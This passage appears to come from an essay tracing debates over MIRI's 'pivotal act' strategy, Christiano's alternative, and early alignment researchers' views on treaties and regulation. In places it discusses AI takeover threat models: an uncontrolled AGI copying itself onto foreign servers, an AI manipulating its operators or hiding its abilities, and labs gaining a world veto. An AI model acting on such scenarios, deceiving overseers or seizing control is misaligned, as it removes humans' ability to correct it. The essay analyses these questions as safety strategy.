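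These concerns are easier to reconcile than they appear in the thread. Critch was mainly criticizing AI companies that intend to carry out a pivotal act. Researchers can study whether such an act is necessary without advising any company to attempt it, though Bensinger had done both.

### Would an aligned AGI settle the question?

Another commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* thought that a developer's attitude to unilateral pivotal acts hardly mattered if its AGI was aligned. A sovereign AI would carry out a pivotal act alone or work through many actors, whichever was best. If the AGI was a corrigible tool, meaning one that accepts correction from its operators, they would presumably ask it what to do, and it would tell them if they had been wrong to favour or oppose a unilateral act. Since everyone can predict this, the commenter argued, the developer's earlier attitude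 shouldn't affect the race. People would care only about which approach seemed more likely to succeed with the AGI's help.

Someone replied to the commenter that a pivotal process might result in nobody building an autonomous AGI, or in people building one only after solving alignment. The commenter accepted this but said that the argument should then be about completing a process before any AGI can carry out a pivotal act, and thought this much less likely to succeed than a Manhattan Project to solve the technical problem.

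The commenter's argument about advice assumes that an aligned AGI already exists, but most of the racing and fear that Critch describes comes earlier. Frightened developers may rush their work so badly that the AGI they build isn't aligned. If intending a pivotal act has the effects Critch expects, the commenter's assumption is less likely to hold.

The commenter would answer that sensible competitors won't be afraid, because they know that any aligned AGI would correct a bad plan. But competitors would have to believe that the company's system was aligned, and that "best" meant best for them as well. They would also have to expect the company to ask an open question, because if the operators of a corrigible tool ask only how to disable their rivals' hardware, it may give them an effective way to do it.

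If the argument did work, it might make the race worse. A company could no longer reassure its competitors by renouncing pivotal acts, because its AGI might later persuade it to carry one out. Competitors would therefore have reason to fear every company close to AGI.

### Many small changes or one decisive event

Jan Kulveit, who had called the pivotal act a wrong-way reduction, objected in this thread that the definition, as he understood it, excludes a process with an 80% chance of getting another 20% of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. He thought it also excludes asking which small shifts would together move the world into a different equilibrium. He complained that people caricature such ideas as Rube Goldberg machines. Bensinger answered that he had meant complexity as a matter of degree. He said a plan with more parts is harder to analyse and has more ways to fail,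 which he considered one drawback among others.

Kulveit thought the dispute came from two deeper disagreements, one about continuity (whether many small acts can smoothly change humanity's course or only abrupt changes can) and the other about how likely catastrophe is by default. Someone nearly certain of doom may favour a gamble that could go very well or very badly, but someone only slightly more hopeful has much more to lose. Because the two sides started from such different assumptions, he expected the discussion to resolve little.

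Bensinger rejected both parts of this account. He saw pivotal acts as "a very specific key that is needed" for a very specific lock, not as a gamble. He also argued that even if change is usually continuous, that doesn't make continuous change good, and that the rarity of pivotal acts doesn't matter if the alternative is dying.

Bensinger also denied starting from a general belief in sudden change. He thought AGI would be an invention, and inventions start working at a particular time. He also expected general intelligence to be powerful across many fields at once, because the fields overlap so much. It is easier to build a machine that can multiply numbers than one that multiplies two-digit and four-digit numbers but not three-digit ones. Similarly, he argued, it would be easier to build an excellent physicist that could also learn some chemistry and biology than one that couldn't learn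 them however many textbooks it read. Human brains have no special machinery for any science, and the ability to model physical surroundings turned out to be enough for all of them. He said his belief in pivotal acts followed from this, because if AGI arrives suddenly and is very dangerous, people have to act fast or die.

Kulveit wasn't satisfied and pointed out that people with MIRI's outlook expect a sudden change in how AI systems work, sudden jumps in what they can do, and salvation through a sudden turn. He found these beliefs more correlated than he would expect and suspected a hidden common cause. He suggested that people begin with an intuition about continuity and then mostly come up with arguments that support it, though he added that this didn't make the arguments wrong.

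Bensinger's explanation for the correlation is reasonable, since a sudden danger leaves less time for a gradual response, but it explains only why the response must be quick. Many institutions could still respond quickly if they had prepared beforehand, as fire brigades and hospitals do. To conclude that a single act is needed, Bensinger must also rely on his pessimism about how well institutions prepare, which is a political judgement and doesn't follow from anything about multiplication or physics.

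Bensinger had used 10% as an example of the chance that a pivotal act would be necessary. Kulveit's guess was "one or two bits more extreme", where each bit halves the odds. He estimated a 2 to 5% chance that the solution would be a pivotal act planned as one, in the way most people on LessWrong think about them. That estimate doesn't cover events that turn out to be decisive without anyone planning them that way.

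Bensinger then gave the same figure, about 2 to 5%, for the opposite view that if the future is saved, pivotal processes will be what saves it. He proposed that each side encourage people to take both ideas seriously while stating its own low estimate. Both figures are guesses, and they are not quite comparable because Bensinger's applies only to futures that turn out well and Kulveit doesn't state that condition.

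They also had different impressions of which ideas carried a stigma. Kulveit agreed that the wider world would view many pivotal acts with suspicion if it paid more attention. But he thought people on LessWrong dismissed the gentler proposals as unworkable or too optimistic. He therefore wanted to discuss stranger possibilities with the general public, and to use LessWrong to discuss more "boring" solutions that most of the world could agree on.

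### Christiano's alternative

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, rejected the pivotal act without proposing another large plan in its place. He wrote *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) partly in response to *AGI Ruin*, and says there that the notion of an AI-enabled pivotal act "seems misguided". He expects aligned AI to shorten the dangerous period in three ways:

- It can advance alignment research.
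- It can demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is.
- It can use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise have used to grow explosively.

Christiano uses "free energy" to mean something like opportunities that nobody has taken yet. If aligned AIs are already doing the profitable work and running most of the computers, a new unaligned AI has fewer opportunities to grow. None of these contributions has to be decisive on its own. Christiano thinks looking for a decisive one leads to unrealistic stories about the future and unrealistic ideas about what AI labs should do.

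He is not particularly optimistic about politics. He agrees with Yudkowsky that stopping everyone from building powerful AI would be a difficult policy problem, requiring a kind of international coordination that has often failed even when the stakes were clear. In 2019 he was 50-50 on whether humanity would rise to a novel challenge with very large stakes, and COVID lowered his confidence. He also thinks AI could go from having a large impact to transforming the world beyond recognition within years, with a real chance that it takes only months.

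Christiano draws more hope from the order in which he expects AI to acquire its abilities. Unlike Yudkowsky, he expects AI to help with research, including alignment research, well before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. It would start by suggesting ideas, finding problems with them and proposing changes. He argues that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it can probably speed up alignment research a great deal too.

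Yudkowsky feared that an AI able to solve alignment could also manipulate its operators. Christiano thinks an AI trained mainly for research, with tools designed for research, is more likely to become superhuman at research than at persuasion. He also argues that people could check its work, because verifying a result is much easier than producing one in almost every field. And if developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, the training should select against any AI that hides its abilities, so people would see slightly less impressive feats before they saw nanotechnology.

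Christiano says he mostly states his disagreements without argument, and those about alignment research in particular are open to doubt. An error in a proof may be easy to find, but an alignment method that passes every available test may still fail on a stronger system. He concedes that helpful AI "doesn't make the problem go away", because if people can't solve alignment, it isn't obvious why AIs would.

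Christiano's political objection doesn't depend on any of this. Many of Yudkowsky's pivotal acts require a lab to gain overwhelming hard power and use it for a limited purpose, such as restricting powerful computers. Christiano points out that the same power would let the lab dictate a new world order. Governments would correctly see that as a threat to their existence, and he thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly they would respond and how hard it would be to take over the world in secret. Nobody outside the lab would have any way to enforce a promise to stop after melting the GPUs.

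Christiano thinks that preferring a pivotal act to ordinary policy influence requires extreme confidence about the details of government, and that Yudkowsky doesn't seem to know enough about government to justify it. He accepts that successful restrictions on powerful computers would be unusual in history, but thinks they are much more likely than Yudkowsky considers survival to be. This comparison is hard for Yudkowsky to answer because his preferred route also requires someone to solve alignment first, which he considers very unlikely.

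Supporters of pivotal acts can still ask Christiano when the danger ends. Better alignment methods don't help if a careless developer doesn't use them, and an AI with little room to grow might still be able to start a pandemic. MIRI wanted to end the acute risk period, while Christiano's three contributions only reduce the danger for as long as aligned AIs stay ahead, though perhaps that is all anyone can expect.

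### Defending people from an AGI that nobody controls

Whether this matters depends on how well people could protect themselves if somebody did build a dangerous AGI. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes took up that problem in October 2022 in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* His question is broader than Yudkowsky's, since people could defend the world either by preventing such AGIs from existing or by surviving their attacks.

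Surviving the attacks would probably require help from aligned AIs, but the law might limit what those AIs could do. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* points out that an AI aligned with its operators' intentions has to behave as they direct, and that the operators are people and companies who are liable if they break the law. An AI that nobody controls has no such limits. If it had copied itself onto a foreign bank's servers, for example, a law-abiding defender might not be allowed to break in and delete it. The piece also warns of a public backlash against any AI that acted outside the law, and the backlash would grow with the AI's power. In an extreme case, the AI might have to take over the world before it could break the law even slightly, which would turn an attempt at defence into a pivotal act.

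Governments could prevent some of this by deciding in advance what defenders may do and who gives the order. That would be a fairly modest pivotal process, and it wouldn't require a new weapon.

Another approach is to make targets harder to attack, so that defenders have less need to hunt down the attacker. A passage in the LessWrong discussion of *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* recommends defences that "armor the sheep" over ones that try to find all the wolves. It argues against relying on a dominant power with universal surveillance, which people often assume is the only way to stop every threat, because this can't work in a world without a dominant power and because a powerful AI could take over a centralised defence and use it to attack. By this standard, Critch's secure internet protects targets, while his emitters go after attackers and would be valuable to any AI that gained control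 of them.

A sceptical commenter in the same discussion asked why people had not already built such defences if they could. The commenter wrote that even after COVID-19, nobody shut down the laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invested massively in fast defences. This objection applies much less to computer security, which companies already buy because ordinary criminals attack them every day, than to defences against engineered pandemics, which few people will pay for until they have lived through one.

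## Whether early alignment researchers considered political alternatives, 2000 to 2016

Yudkowsky considered political answers to the danger from AI in print as early as 2001 and rejected them. He therefore avoided the most obvious form of the solutionism trap, which is never asking whether the best answer might not be technological. It is less clear whether he and his colleagues compared the options carefully, or whether their reasons were good.

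The Singularity Institute began in 2000 with the mission of creating a "Friendly", self-improving AI. "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI that helps people and doesn't harm them. The institute planned to build this AI itself. In a video that appeared online in 2011, Yudkowsky was still explaining that someone had to build it and that the institute would do so.

### Regulation and relinquishment in 2001

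Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, expected a successful Friendly AI to become something like an operating system for the whole Solar System, which he called a "Sysop". It would leave people free to do nearly anything except harm each other. He argued for it with an early version of Arbital's deck of cards, saying that if many AIs each ran their own territory, an aggressive one would eventually appear and take everything that wasn't perfectly defended. The AI, rather than the programmers or voters, would decide whether having a Sysop was a good idea.

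About five of the nearly 280 pages deal with regulating AI or giving it up. His case against regulation was mostly about competence. He expected the smartest researchers to run the most advanced projects and to handle safety best. A review board would then help only if it was more competent than at least one leading project, and it would impose its ideas on all the others. He expected Congress to require whatever sounded safest, such as unbreakable rules modelled on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which he thought wouldn't work.

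He also doubted that inspectors could check what mattered. An inspector can confirm that a self-replicating machine encrypts its own blueprint, but not that programmers were honest with themselves when they explained their values to an AI. He compared this to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, because someone who doesn't understand modularity will write code that looks modular but probably isn't.

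The point about inspection has held up well, since nobody can yet certify that a very capable AI is aligned. It counts against rules on how to make such an AI safe, but not against a ban on building one or a limit on how much computing power a project may use. His trust in the leading projects held up less well, and he dropped it himself.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, proposed relinquishment, meaning a decision to give up a technology. Yudkowsky objected to Joy's use of "we". If "we" could decide not to develop AI, he wrote, "we" could more easily end world hunger. He wanted to see a test case first, such as the whole world giving up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses. The most he could imagine was a ban by the United States and most other countries. He expected computing to keep getting cheaper, which would bring AI within reach of countries that ignored the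 ban, then of smaller groups, and finally of a lone hacker in a basement. He also argued that a failed ban would do harm, because it would drive research out of public view and give the lead to people who cared less about safety.

He preferred "selective support", choosing which technology should arrive first and speeding up its development. A campaign for a law achieves little until it has enough votes, whereas each extra supporter of a research project helps a little. This is an advantage only if the project can succeed.

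Much of the political argument depended on a technical forecast that a lone hacker could build dangerous AI. Twenty-five years later, the most capable systems come from a small number of companies with enormous data centres. Computing got cheaper, but developers' demand for it grew even faster. Better algorithms may still let a hacker build dangerous AI, but anyone enforcing a ban in the meantime would have had far fewer places to monitor than Yudkowsky expected.

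One passage shows how small a role he gave the public. If a project found that its AI had begun improving itself very fast, he wanted the project to call the institute's safety specialist. He wanted the specialist to tell no one else, not even him, unless society had become used to the idea, because the news might start a worldwide panic. He argued against regulators by citing the principle that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" works badly as a social process. Critics of pivotal acts later made much the same objection to his own plans.

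### Asking an AI what humanity wants

Yudkowsky became more worried about the technical problem soon afterwards. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he writes that in late 2002 he looked back at his AI proposals from 1997 and realised how wrong they had been. But the plan stayed the same. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagined finding the money and the people, solving the technical problems and starting a superintelligence before anyone else built one that merely improved itself.

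In "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agree. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition". The AI would make the same kind of inference for everybody, about much harder questions.

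Under the "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" proposal, the AI would weigh how strong and clear people's preferences were rather than count votes, so a weak, confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about, and would give less weight to wishes that people today would find hard to understand. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to work out, the attempt was supposed to fail visibly and safely.

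The charge of replacing politics with engineering fits this plan better than it fits any later one. Politics lets people who disagree negotiate decisions they can live with, whereas here a machine would predict the result. Yudkowsky saw the danger of humans doing this, and wrote that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thought a superintelligence was different because humans extrapolate badly and have an evolved tendency to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". He also meant the plan to stop the programmers from imposing their own values, so it was hardly an attempt to seize power for a faction. But everyone else would have had to trust that the programmers had built what they described.

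### Unanimous, majoritarian and local strategies

Yudkowsky made his fullest early argument about strategy in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) reported that he could find no major works on the subject to cite. The chapter mattered to the field because he announced it as the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people to redirect their links from *Creating Friendly AI* to the chapter.

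He sorts strategies by whose cooperation they need:

- A *unanimous* strategy needs everyone, so a single defector or small group can wreck it.
- A *majoritarian* strategy needs most of a large existing group, such as a country's voters or the members of the United Nations.
- A *local* strategy needs only enough talent, money and determination in one place to complete a particular task.

Which one can work depends on facts about AI, and he describes four scenarios.

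| What AI turns out to be like | What survival requires |
| --- | --- |
| The first AI can't cause a catastrophe alone, and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a few unfriendly ones | A majoritarian strategy: most developers must build Friendly AI |
| The first AI can't cause a catastrophe alone, and one Friendly AI working with human institutions can hold off any number of unfriendly ones | An easy local strategy |
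| The first AI to cross some threshold of intelligence can destroy humanity if it is unfriendly, or protect it if it is Friendly | A difficult local strategy: someone must get it right first time, before anyone less careful gets there |
| One AI can destroy humanity whatever Friendly AIs do, and no AI can stop people from building more | A unanimous strategy, which he considers impossible |

He thought the third scenario, which he called a first-mover effect, was the most likely. An AI thinking a million times faster than a person might go from solving a problem in protein chemistry to working nanotechnology in about a week. If so, good behavior by most developers would not protect anyone from whoever built such an AI first. He added that whether a single defector can do this much damage is a fact of nature that people can't change.

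He made the case for a pivotal act several years before the term existed. He wrote that AIs designed to stay below some level of ability don't help unless they can defeat other AIs or prevent them from existing.

He didn't dismiss politics altogether. In the majoritarian scenario, he could imagine a law that made researchers publish their safety plans or penalised those whose AIs caused damage. He was also unsure about the first-mover effect, and wanted a plan that wouldn't leave people worse off if AI improved slowly. If it did, he thought it should be possible to switch to making most AIs Friendly.

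He offers little evidence about politics. He says that majoritarian strategies take decades and enormous effort, and that history books mislead people by focusing on the few movements that succeeded. He grants that raising a hundred million dollars is hard and that global political change is not impossible, but he considers the money "vastly easier" to get.

That comparison is unfair because the hundred million dollars pays only for an attempt, while the political change is a finished result. The political change should be compared with building a Friendly AI that works the first time, which he calls a technical challenge of extreme difficulty. His warning about history books also applies to research projects, since people remember the Manhattan Project and forget most of the laboratories that spent their money and produced nothing. His discussion of the three strategies doesn't examine a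 single treaty, regulator or arms-control agreement. He had an excuse for not citing books about the politics of AI, but plenty of books about the politics of nuclear weapons were available.

A more basic problem is that Yudkowsky puts halting a technology among the unanimous strategies. A ban needs nearly everyone to comply, but a majority with inspectors and police can stop a minority that disagrees, which is how most laws work. His comparison with the speed of light has the same flaw. Governments may be able to change how many people are in a position to finish an AI, even though nobody can change how much damage a finished one could do. He reasoned more like this in 2021, when he talked about threats of force against former allies and control of the chip supply.

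Yudkowsky could fairly answer that enforcement also has to succeed every time, and that a week is too short for a court case. That makes a permanent ban look fragile, but it is a weaker objection to a ban that lasts twenty years and is useful for that long. He said a majoritarian strategy needs about two decades, and that much time has passed since the draft, although he could not have known it would. He has since changed his mind about stopping. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares, says that stopping is "not impossible" and might not even be very hard.

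### Work on cooperation in the same circle

Other people around MIRI took international politics more seriously. Carl Shulman was working on AI treaties by July 2009, when he gave a paper called *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions* at a philosophy conference near Barcelona. That was twelve years before he told Yudkowsky about the chip supply chain.

The next year he joined Yudkowsky, Salamon and others in writing *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), a short statement of the institute's case. They spent one sentence on a global treaty to restrict AI, arguing that it would be difficult to enforce because AI promises great benefits and gives whoever has it a competitive advantage. They didn't discuss which countries would cheat or how anyone would catch them. They also suspected that powerful AI would depend more on new software insights than on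 faster machines, which would have made it harder to police by monitoring hardware.

But the same paper lists "institutional improvements" among four kinds of research worth starting. This category includes methods for international cooperation on AI, and for avoiding an arms race that the competitor most willing to give up safety for speed might win. The paper cites Shulman here. So the group wanted somebody to study cooperation, even though it rejected a treaty as its main plan.

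*International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that governments may well build AGI first, since a competent military would be unlikely to leave such research in private hands. It also argues that hostility between countries could lead them to take more risks and make worse judgments. Its author hesitated to spread the argument too widely, in case talk of an arms race helped start one.

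Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford studied the dangers of acting alone. *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) built on a paper about the curse by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg. Armstrong proved that if the agents are identical, the best strategy they could all follow is also an equilibrium, meaning that none gains by departing from it alone. In principle, well-meaning groups could therefore settle on a cautious rule and stick to it. But AI projects are not identical, and each may think that it is the exception.

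Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy's survey *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015) is the best evidence that the field did not ignore politics. It covers societal proposals, including review boards, international surveillance, outlawing AGI and restricting hardware, alongside proposals for constraining AGI from outside and for designing it to be safe. By then people outside the field were writing on the subject too. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) cites both the survey and a 2013 law-review article by Wilson on using international law against global catastrophic risks from new technologies.

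Bostrom, who directed the Oxford institute, gave collaboration its most prominent treatment in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that it would reduce haste, allow more spending on safety, avoid violent conflict and help people share ideas about controlling AI. He proposed a common principle that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. He also took seriously the possibility that the leading project would become powerful enough to dominate the world, and saw this as a reason to start collaborating early, before anyone knew who would be in the lead.

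This work shows that some early alignment researchers did think of a treaty, though it does not show that one would have succeeded. Critics could more accurately complain that the people studying cooperation had little effect on what MIRI did.

### "Just go do it"

Under its published strategy for 2013, MIRI put less effort into public outreach and shifted its research towards the mathematics of Friendly AI, leaving a minority of the research budget for strategic questions.

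That October, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, explained MIRI's strategy to three sceptics: Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the AI researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei (later a co-founder of Anthropic). In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky says that civilization didn't seem to be handling the problem and he didn't expect this to change, "so our mission: just go do it."

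He had never had much hope of going to an AGI project thirty years later, when it was about to destroy the world, and giving it results that would make its AI safe. He thought the project would have to care about safety from the start, far more than any did in 2013. He said it didn't have to be in MIRI's basement, but the people running it had to be worried enough. In 2001 he had trusted the leading projects to look after safety and used this as an argument against regulation. By 2013 he no longer trusted them, but he didn't revisit the argument.

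Muehlhauser had a better reason for not working on politics. MIRI had spent most of its history on strategy, community-building and training people to reason well, and other groups, including the Oxford institute, had since taken over this work. Technical work also attracted brilliant people, and he hoped they would think about strategy as well. He was starting a reading group on a draft of *Superintelligence* for some MIRI workshop attendees. This is a reasonable division of labour for a small organisation, and specialising in technical work does not in itself make an organisation solutionist.

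Yudkowsky's pessimism depended on his technical views. He told the visitors he would be much more optimistic if he expected a series of AI disasters, each somewhat worse than the last, "that people could plot on neat charts". He expected a self-improving AI to skip that stage, so civilization would never see the problem coming.

Steinhardt said that developers had good reasons to solve part of the problem, how to give an AI the right goals, before anyone had superhuman AI. "Great! Who's working on it?" Yudkowsky asked. Steinhardt didn't know of anyone, and Yudkowsky said he believed this would still be true in thirty years. On a broad reading, he was wrong well within ten years, because OpenAI and DeepMind were soon training AI systems on human judgements of what they should do. He would say that this isn't the problem he meant and that these methods won't hold for a superintelligence, but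 he still badly underestimated how much effort the industry would make.

MIRI's formal purpose had already become more modest than "just go do it". Early in 2013 Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky compromised on new bylaws. Under these, MIRI exists to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, by doing research, raising awareness and advising others, and by building such an intelligence itself only "as necessary". Muehlhauser hoped that it wouldn't be necessary, while Yudkowsky usually talked as if MIRI or something very like it would build the intelligence. The bylaws allowed for other routes to safety, including political ones, though the year's budget left almost no money for them.

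### From a sovereign to a task

Between about 2014 and 2016, MIRI lowered its technical ambitions. It had been planning a sovereign AI that would carry out humanity's extrapolated wishes, but came to prefer a Task AGI that would make the world stable so that people could take on the harder problem later. The date of this change is uncertain. Someone familiar with MIRI remembered a deliberate switch around 2016 but wasn't confident of the year, and Arbital articles already described both kinds of AI in 2015.

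In 2017 MIRI made a stable period part of its official strategy, but the question behind this change was older. After a conference in 2011, participants in a workshop on AI strategy asked how hard it would be to stabilise the world so that work on Friendly AI could go slowly. They also asked how much a Friendly AI team would have to spend on security, and whether it could do its research on a floating settlement at sea.

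One participant in later discussions at MIRI recalls suggesting that an aligned AI might make billions of dollars. The others replied that a pivotal act had to be much bigger. The participant also remembers them rejecting weaker technologies and thinking that only an aligned Task AGI would be enough.

A Task AGI is easier to align than a sovereign, but it makes the political problem worse in one respect. People have to trust whoever controls a Task AGI for as long as it is used, whereas they have to trust a sovereign's builders only while they are building it. Arbital's article on Task AGI concedes that it may tempt its users in ways that a sovereign would not. So MIRI had moved to a design that depends more on good human institutions, without doing much more work on them.

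### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai had argued against MIRI's plan since 2004. In December 2025 he wrote on LessWrong that the plan as it stood in about 2013, to build a world-altering Friendly AI, had been a mistake even given what people knew at the time. He thought a small team would have to improvise its own theory of ethics and would miss obscure safety problems. In his view, the team might also gain the power to change the world as it liked, and it would expose everyone to a risk that most people had never accepted. He also thought the attempt had helped to start a race.

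Steven Byrnes replied, partly as devil's advocate. He agreed that these were terrible features of the plan but thought they were also features of the situation. Having an international laboratory build superintelligence would be fairer, he argued, but somebody there would still end up with enormous power and still miss the obscure problems. As Byrnes understood it, MIRI's pitch had always been that its plan was very bad and every other plan was worse. Listing the plan's faults did not answer that argument, so he asked Dai what the alternative was.

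Dai's alternative was to produce many more geniuses, by cloning or embryo selection, and to delay serious AI work until they had grown up and could take on the problem. The delay is a political demand, but producing geniuses is a technological fix, and a slower one than MIRI's. Byrnes doubted that the plan would help. He pointed out that today's geniuses mostly don't work on AI safety, and he thought they had done more to bring dangerous AI closer than to make it safe.

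Yudkowsky considered human enhancement in his 2008 chapter but left it to others, mainly because he expected it to arrive too late. He also feared that regulators wouldn't approve the experiments. He wrote that he had no strong confidence that Friendly AI was easier or safer, and that he might switch jobs if someone found a better route. One commenter thought this should count in his favour. He was much more open-minded about enhancement than about bans.

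That commenter, who had spent hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, also denied that MIRI had planned to take over the world itself. Someone else cited the 2011 video in response. Both may be right, since the video predates the new bylaws and most of the commenter's experience came after them.

Another critic in the discussion complained that MIRI had kept its research closed and trusted nobody else to build superintelligence. The complaint about secrecy is fair for MIRI after 2018, when it stopped publishing most of its results, but weak for 2013. The same critic suggested that if MIRI had worked harder on governance, public statements calling for restraint might have come a year or two earlier. The critic was replying to someone who had already argued that even very good governance only provides more time, so the final answer has to come from technical research. But that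 person also wanted both funded, because the first efforts in a neglected area usually achieve the most. In 2013 hardly anyone was working on AI treaties, so by that reasoning MIRI should have moved at least some of its budget from mathematics to politics.

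## What a pivotal act would leave for people to govern

By 2017, MIRI wanted a pivotal act to postpone humanity's largest political decisions, because it thought that settling them in a hurry would be catastrophic. That aim is close to Weinberg's hope of buying time, and very different from replacing politics with a machine. But somebody would have to govern in the meantime, and MIRI published much less about that.

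### Eight steps back from a good future

In its fundraising post, MIRI started from the outcome it wanted, asked how that outcome would most likely come about, and repeated the question until it reached something people could do at the time. Each step in the resulting list depends on the one after it:

1. A good long-run future for all sentient beings. MIRI thought nobody could yet say much about what this would look like, and that anyone who rushed to lock in one version would probably make catastrophic mistakes.
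2. A stable period in which "relevant actors" gain the knowledge and judgement to choose well.
3. An end to the acute risk period, since people under that much time pressure would make permanent decisions badly.
4. A technology that can end the acute risk period.
5. AGI systems that develop this technology by carrying out a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks.
6. A minimal aligned AGI, with no more capabilities than those tasks require.
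7. An "operationally adequate" project to build it. The project needs a long enough lead to spend time on safety, and its developers have to understand what every part of their system is doing.
8. Leading researchers who deliberately choose designs that are easy to understand and align. MIRI expected that most other designs would take years of extra work to align afterwards.

Most of the political questions arise in the stable period, which MIRI left vague. The "relevant actors" could be governments, the project's own staff or everyone alive, which would be very different arrangements. In a footnote, MIRI added that other, less likely paths to a good outcome also deserved some of the world's effort. It didn't name any, so readers can't tell whether it had treaties in mind.

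MIRI's own research addressed only the last step, but at least two people mistook the whole list for MIRI's organisational plan. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* (2018) explained that the list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well. MIRI was not trying to develop AGI, but wanted to help future developers choose designs that people could align. This is a good answer to anyone who thought that MIRI was planning in 2017 to carry out the act, but a weaker answer to the complaint about solutionism. Developers may well read a description of the most likely route to success as advice, and Rob Bensinger later advised the leading groups to take that route.

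A reader of the clarification asked when MIRI would explain its strategy further, as it had promised. The reply was that some of the topics were sensitive, and that MIRI had repeatedly failed to word its thoughts in a way it felt comfortable publishing.

### What the project would have to be like

Yudkowsky had already written down part of the missing explanation in November 2017, for an AI researcher who asked him what a good AGI project would need. MIRI released the document, lightly edited, in 2022. It grades projects on six dimensions, and Yudkowsky's standard for an adequate project is high:

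| Dimension | What an adequate project has |
| --- | --- |
| Trustworthy command | Everyone in charge, including the board, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is. The board accepts that technical leaders may be ready to erase the disks if it suddenly decides to publish the AI. |
| Closure | Everyone agrees to keep the research secret, and staff learn only what they need to know. |
| Operational security | Major governments can't quietly steal the work without an unusual effort. |
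| Commitment to the common good | Leaders aim for something like humanity's extrapolated volition in the long run, and hold back from many things that seem good to them in the short run. |
| Alignment mindset | A technical lead with a deep understanding of alignment has practically unlimited influence inside the organisation. |
| Resources | The project is about two years ahead of everyone else. |

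Much of this list is about the character of the people in charge, so whoever wrote it didn't think good engineering was enough. But the list relies almost entirely on the project to restrain itself, and gives no court, legislature or foreign government a role in checking it. According to *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, trustworthy command also meant that non-technical leaders couldn't interfere if technical leaders needed to abort the project or delete its code. That makes the project easier to stop, which is probably the right way to err, but it doesn't help anyone stop technical leaders who have decided to go ahead.

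Secrecy adds to the problem. Yudkowsky expected that for at least a year the project would have an AGI that it couldn't yet align well enough for a pivotal act. During that year, anyone who got hold of the code could remove its safeguards, run it at full power and destroy the world. On those assumptions the case for secrecy is strong. But secrecy would also prevent people from consenting to the plan or having a say in it, because they wouldn't know about it.

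Yudkowsky didn't expect government control to fix this. A project directly answerable to Donald Trump or Vladimir Putin did not meet even his lowest grade for commitment to the common good. He described a single global project that would not answer to either of them or to the United Nations Security Council, and could spend ten or more extra years on alignment. He called it "unrealistic" and advised people not to try to create it, because they would only produce another competitor with an unaligned AGI. He also thought that in 2017 a worried researcher had no good project to join. When the document came out five years later, a MIRI colleague said that no existing project was close to adequate on all six dimensions.

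Yudkowsky expected the first Task AGI to be far weaker than a real superintelligence and unable to defend anyone against one. Its operators would therefore have to supervise every powerful system, including those of other AGI projects, so closely that it would be simpler to run any further tasks themselves. All superhuman science and engineering would then have "a single effective veto point". Whoever commanded the first project could forbid people to upload themselves, enhance their intelligence or build a sovereign AI, and a bad decision could permanently ruin the long-run future. This is why he cared so much about the commanders' values.

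So the AI's task might be small, but its operators would have something like a veto over the most important technologies on Earth, with no fixed end date. Yudkowsky didn't want a simple majority to control that veto. He feared that people might vote that digital minds aren't real people, which could leave 99.9% of all future minds without civil rights. He thought an appeal to democracy would defeat itself if it ended with almost nobody able to vote. That worry is reasonable, but in practice his solution leaves the veto with people who agree with him about digital minds.

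### Handing the decision back

In October 2022, Nate Soares responded to a question people often asked him, whether a small part of humanity should have so much control over the future. He said it was morally imperative that no small group directly decide how the future goes. But he believed that if humanity survived, some small group would have had to act, because no competent worldwide collaboration was in charge. He thought that group should prevent the catastrophe without otherwise shaping the future.

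In Soares's account, the actors first stabilise the world so that nobody can destroy it with AGI, then hand the larger questions to some healthy process that lets people's moral views keep improving. He compared locking in today's values to the ancient Romans locking in theirs. For the same reason, he didn't want an immediate, binding popular vote on every aspect of the future. He thought the actors could avoid much of the danger by not rushing, since the time pressure would be gone.

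Soares was fairly optimistic about who would do this. He said the researchers he knew took egalitarianism and moral humility for granted. He guessed that working out what he would want if he were much wiser would give almost the same result as doing so for all of humanity, perhaps because a wiser Soares would choose to consult everyone. He may be right about himself, but anyone seeking unusual power could make the same claim, and outsiders couldn't test it until after the act.

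One commenter thought Soares was looking for a neutral way to let values develop, and argued that none exists. They said there are many ways to work out what people would want on reflection, most of them bad, and whoever picks one will be guided by their own values. A defender answered that Soares only wanted the operators not to favour their own present values over other people's, or over what people might come to value later, and wasn't promising a neutral method. Operators have a better chance of keeping that smaller promise. But they would still have to decide who takes part in the process, including whether digital minds do, before it could produce any decisions.

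### After an act that works

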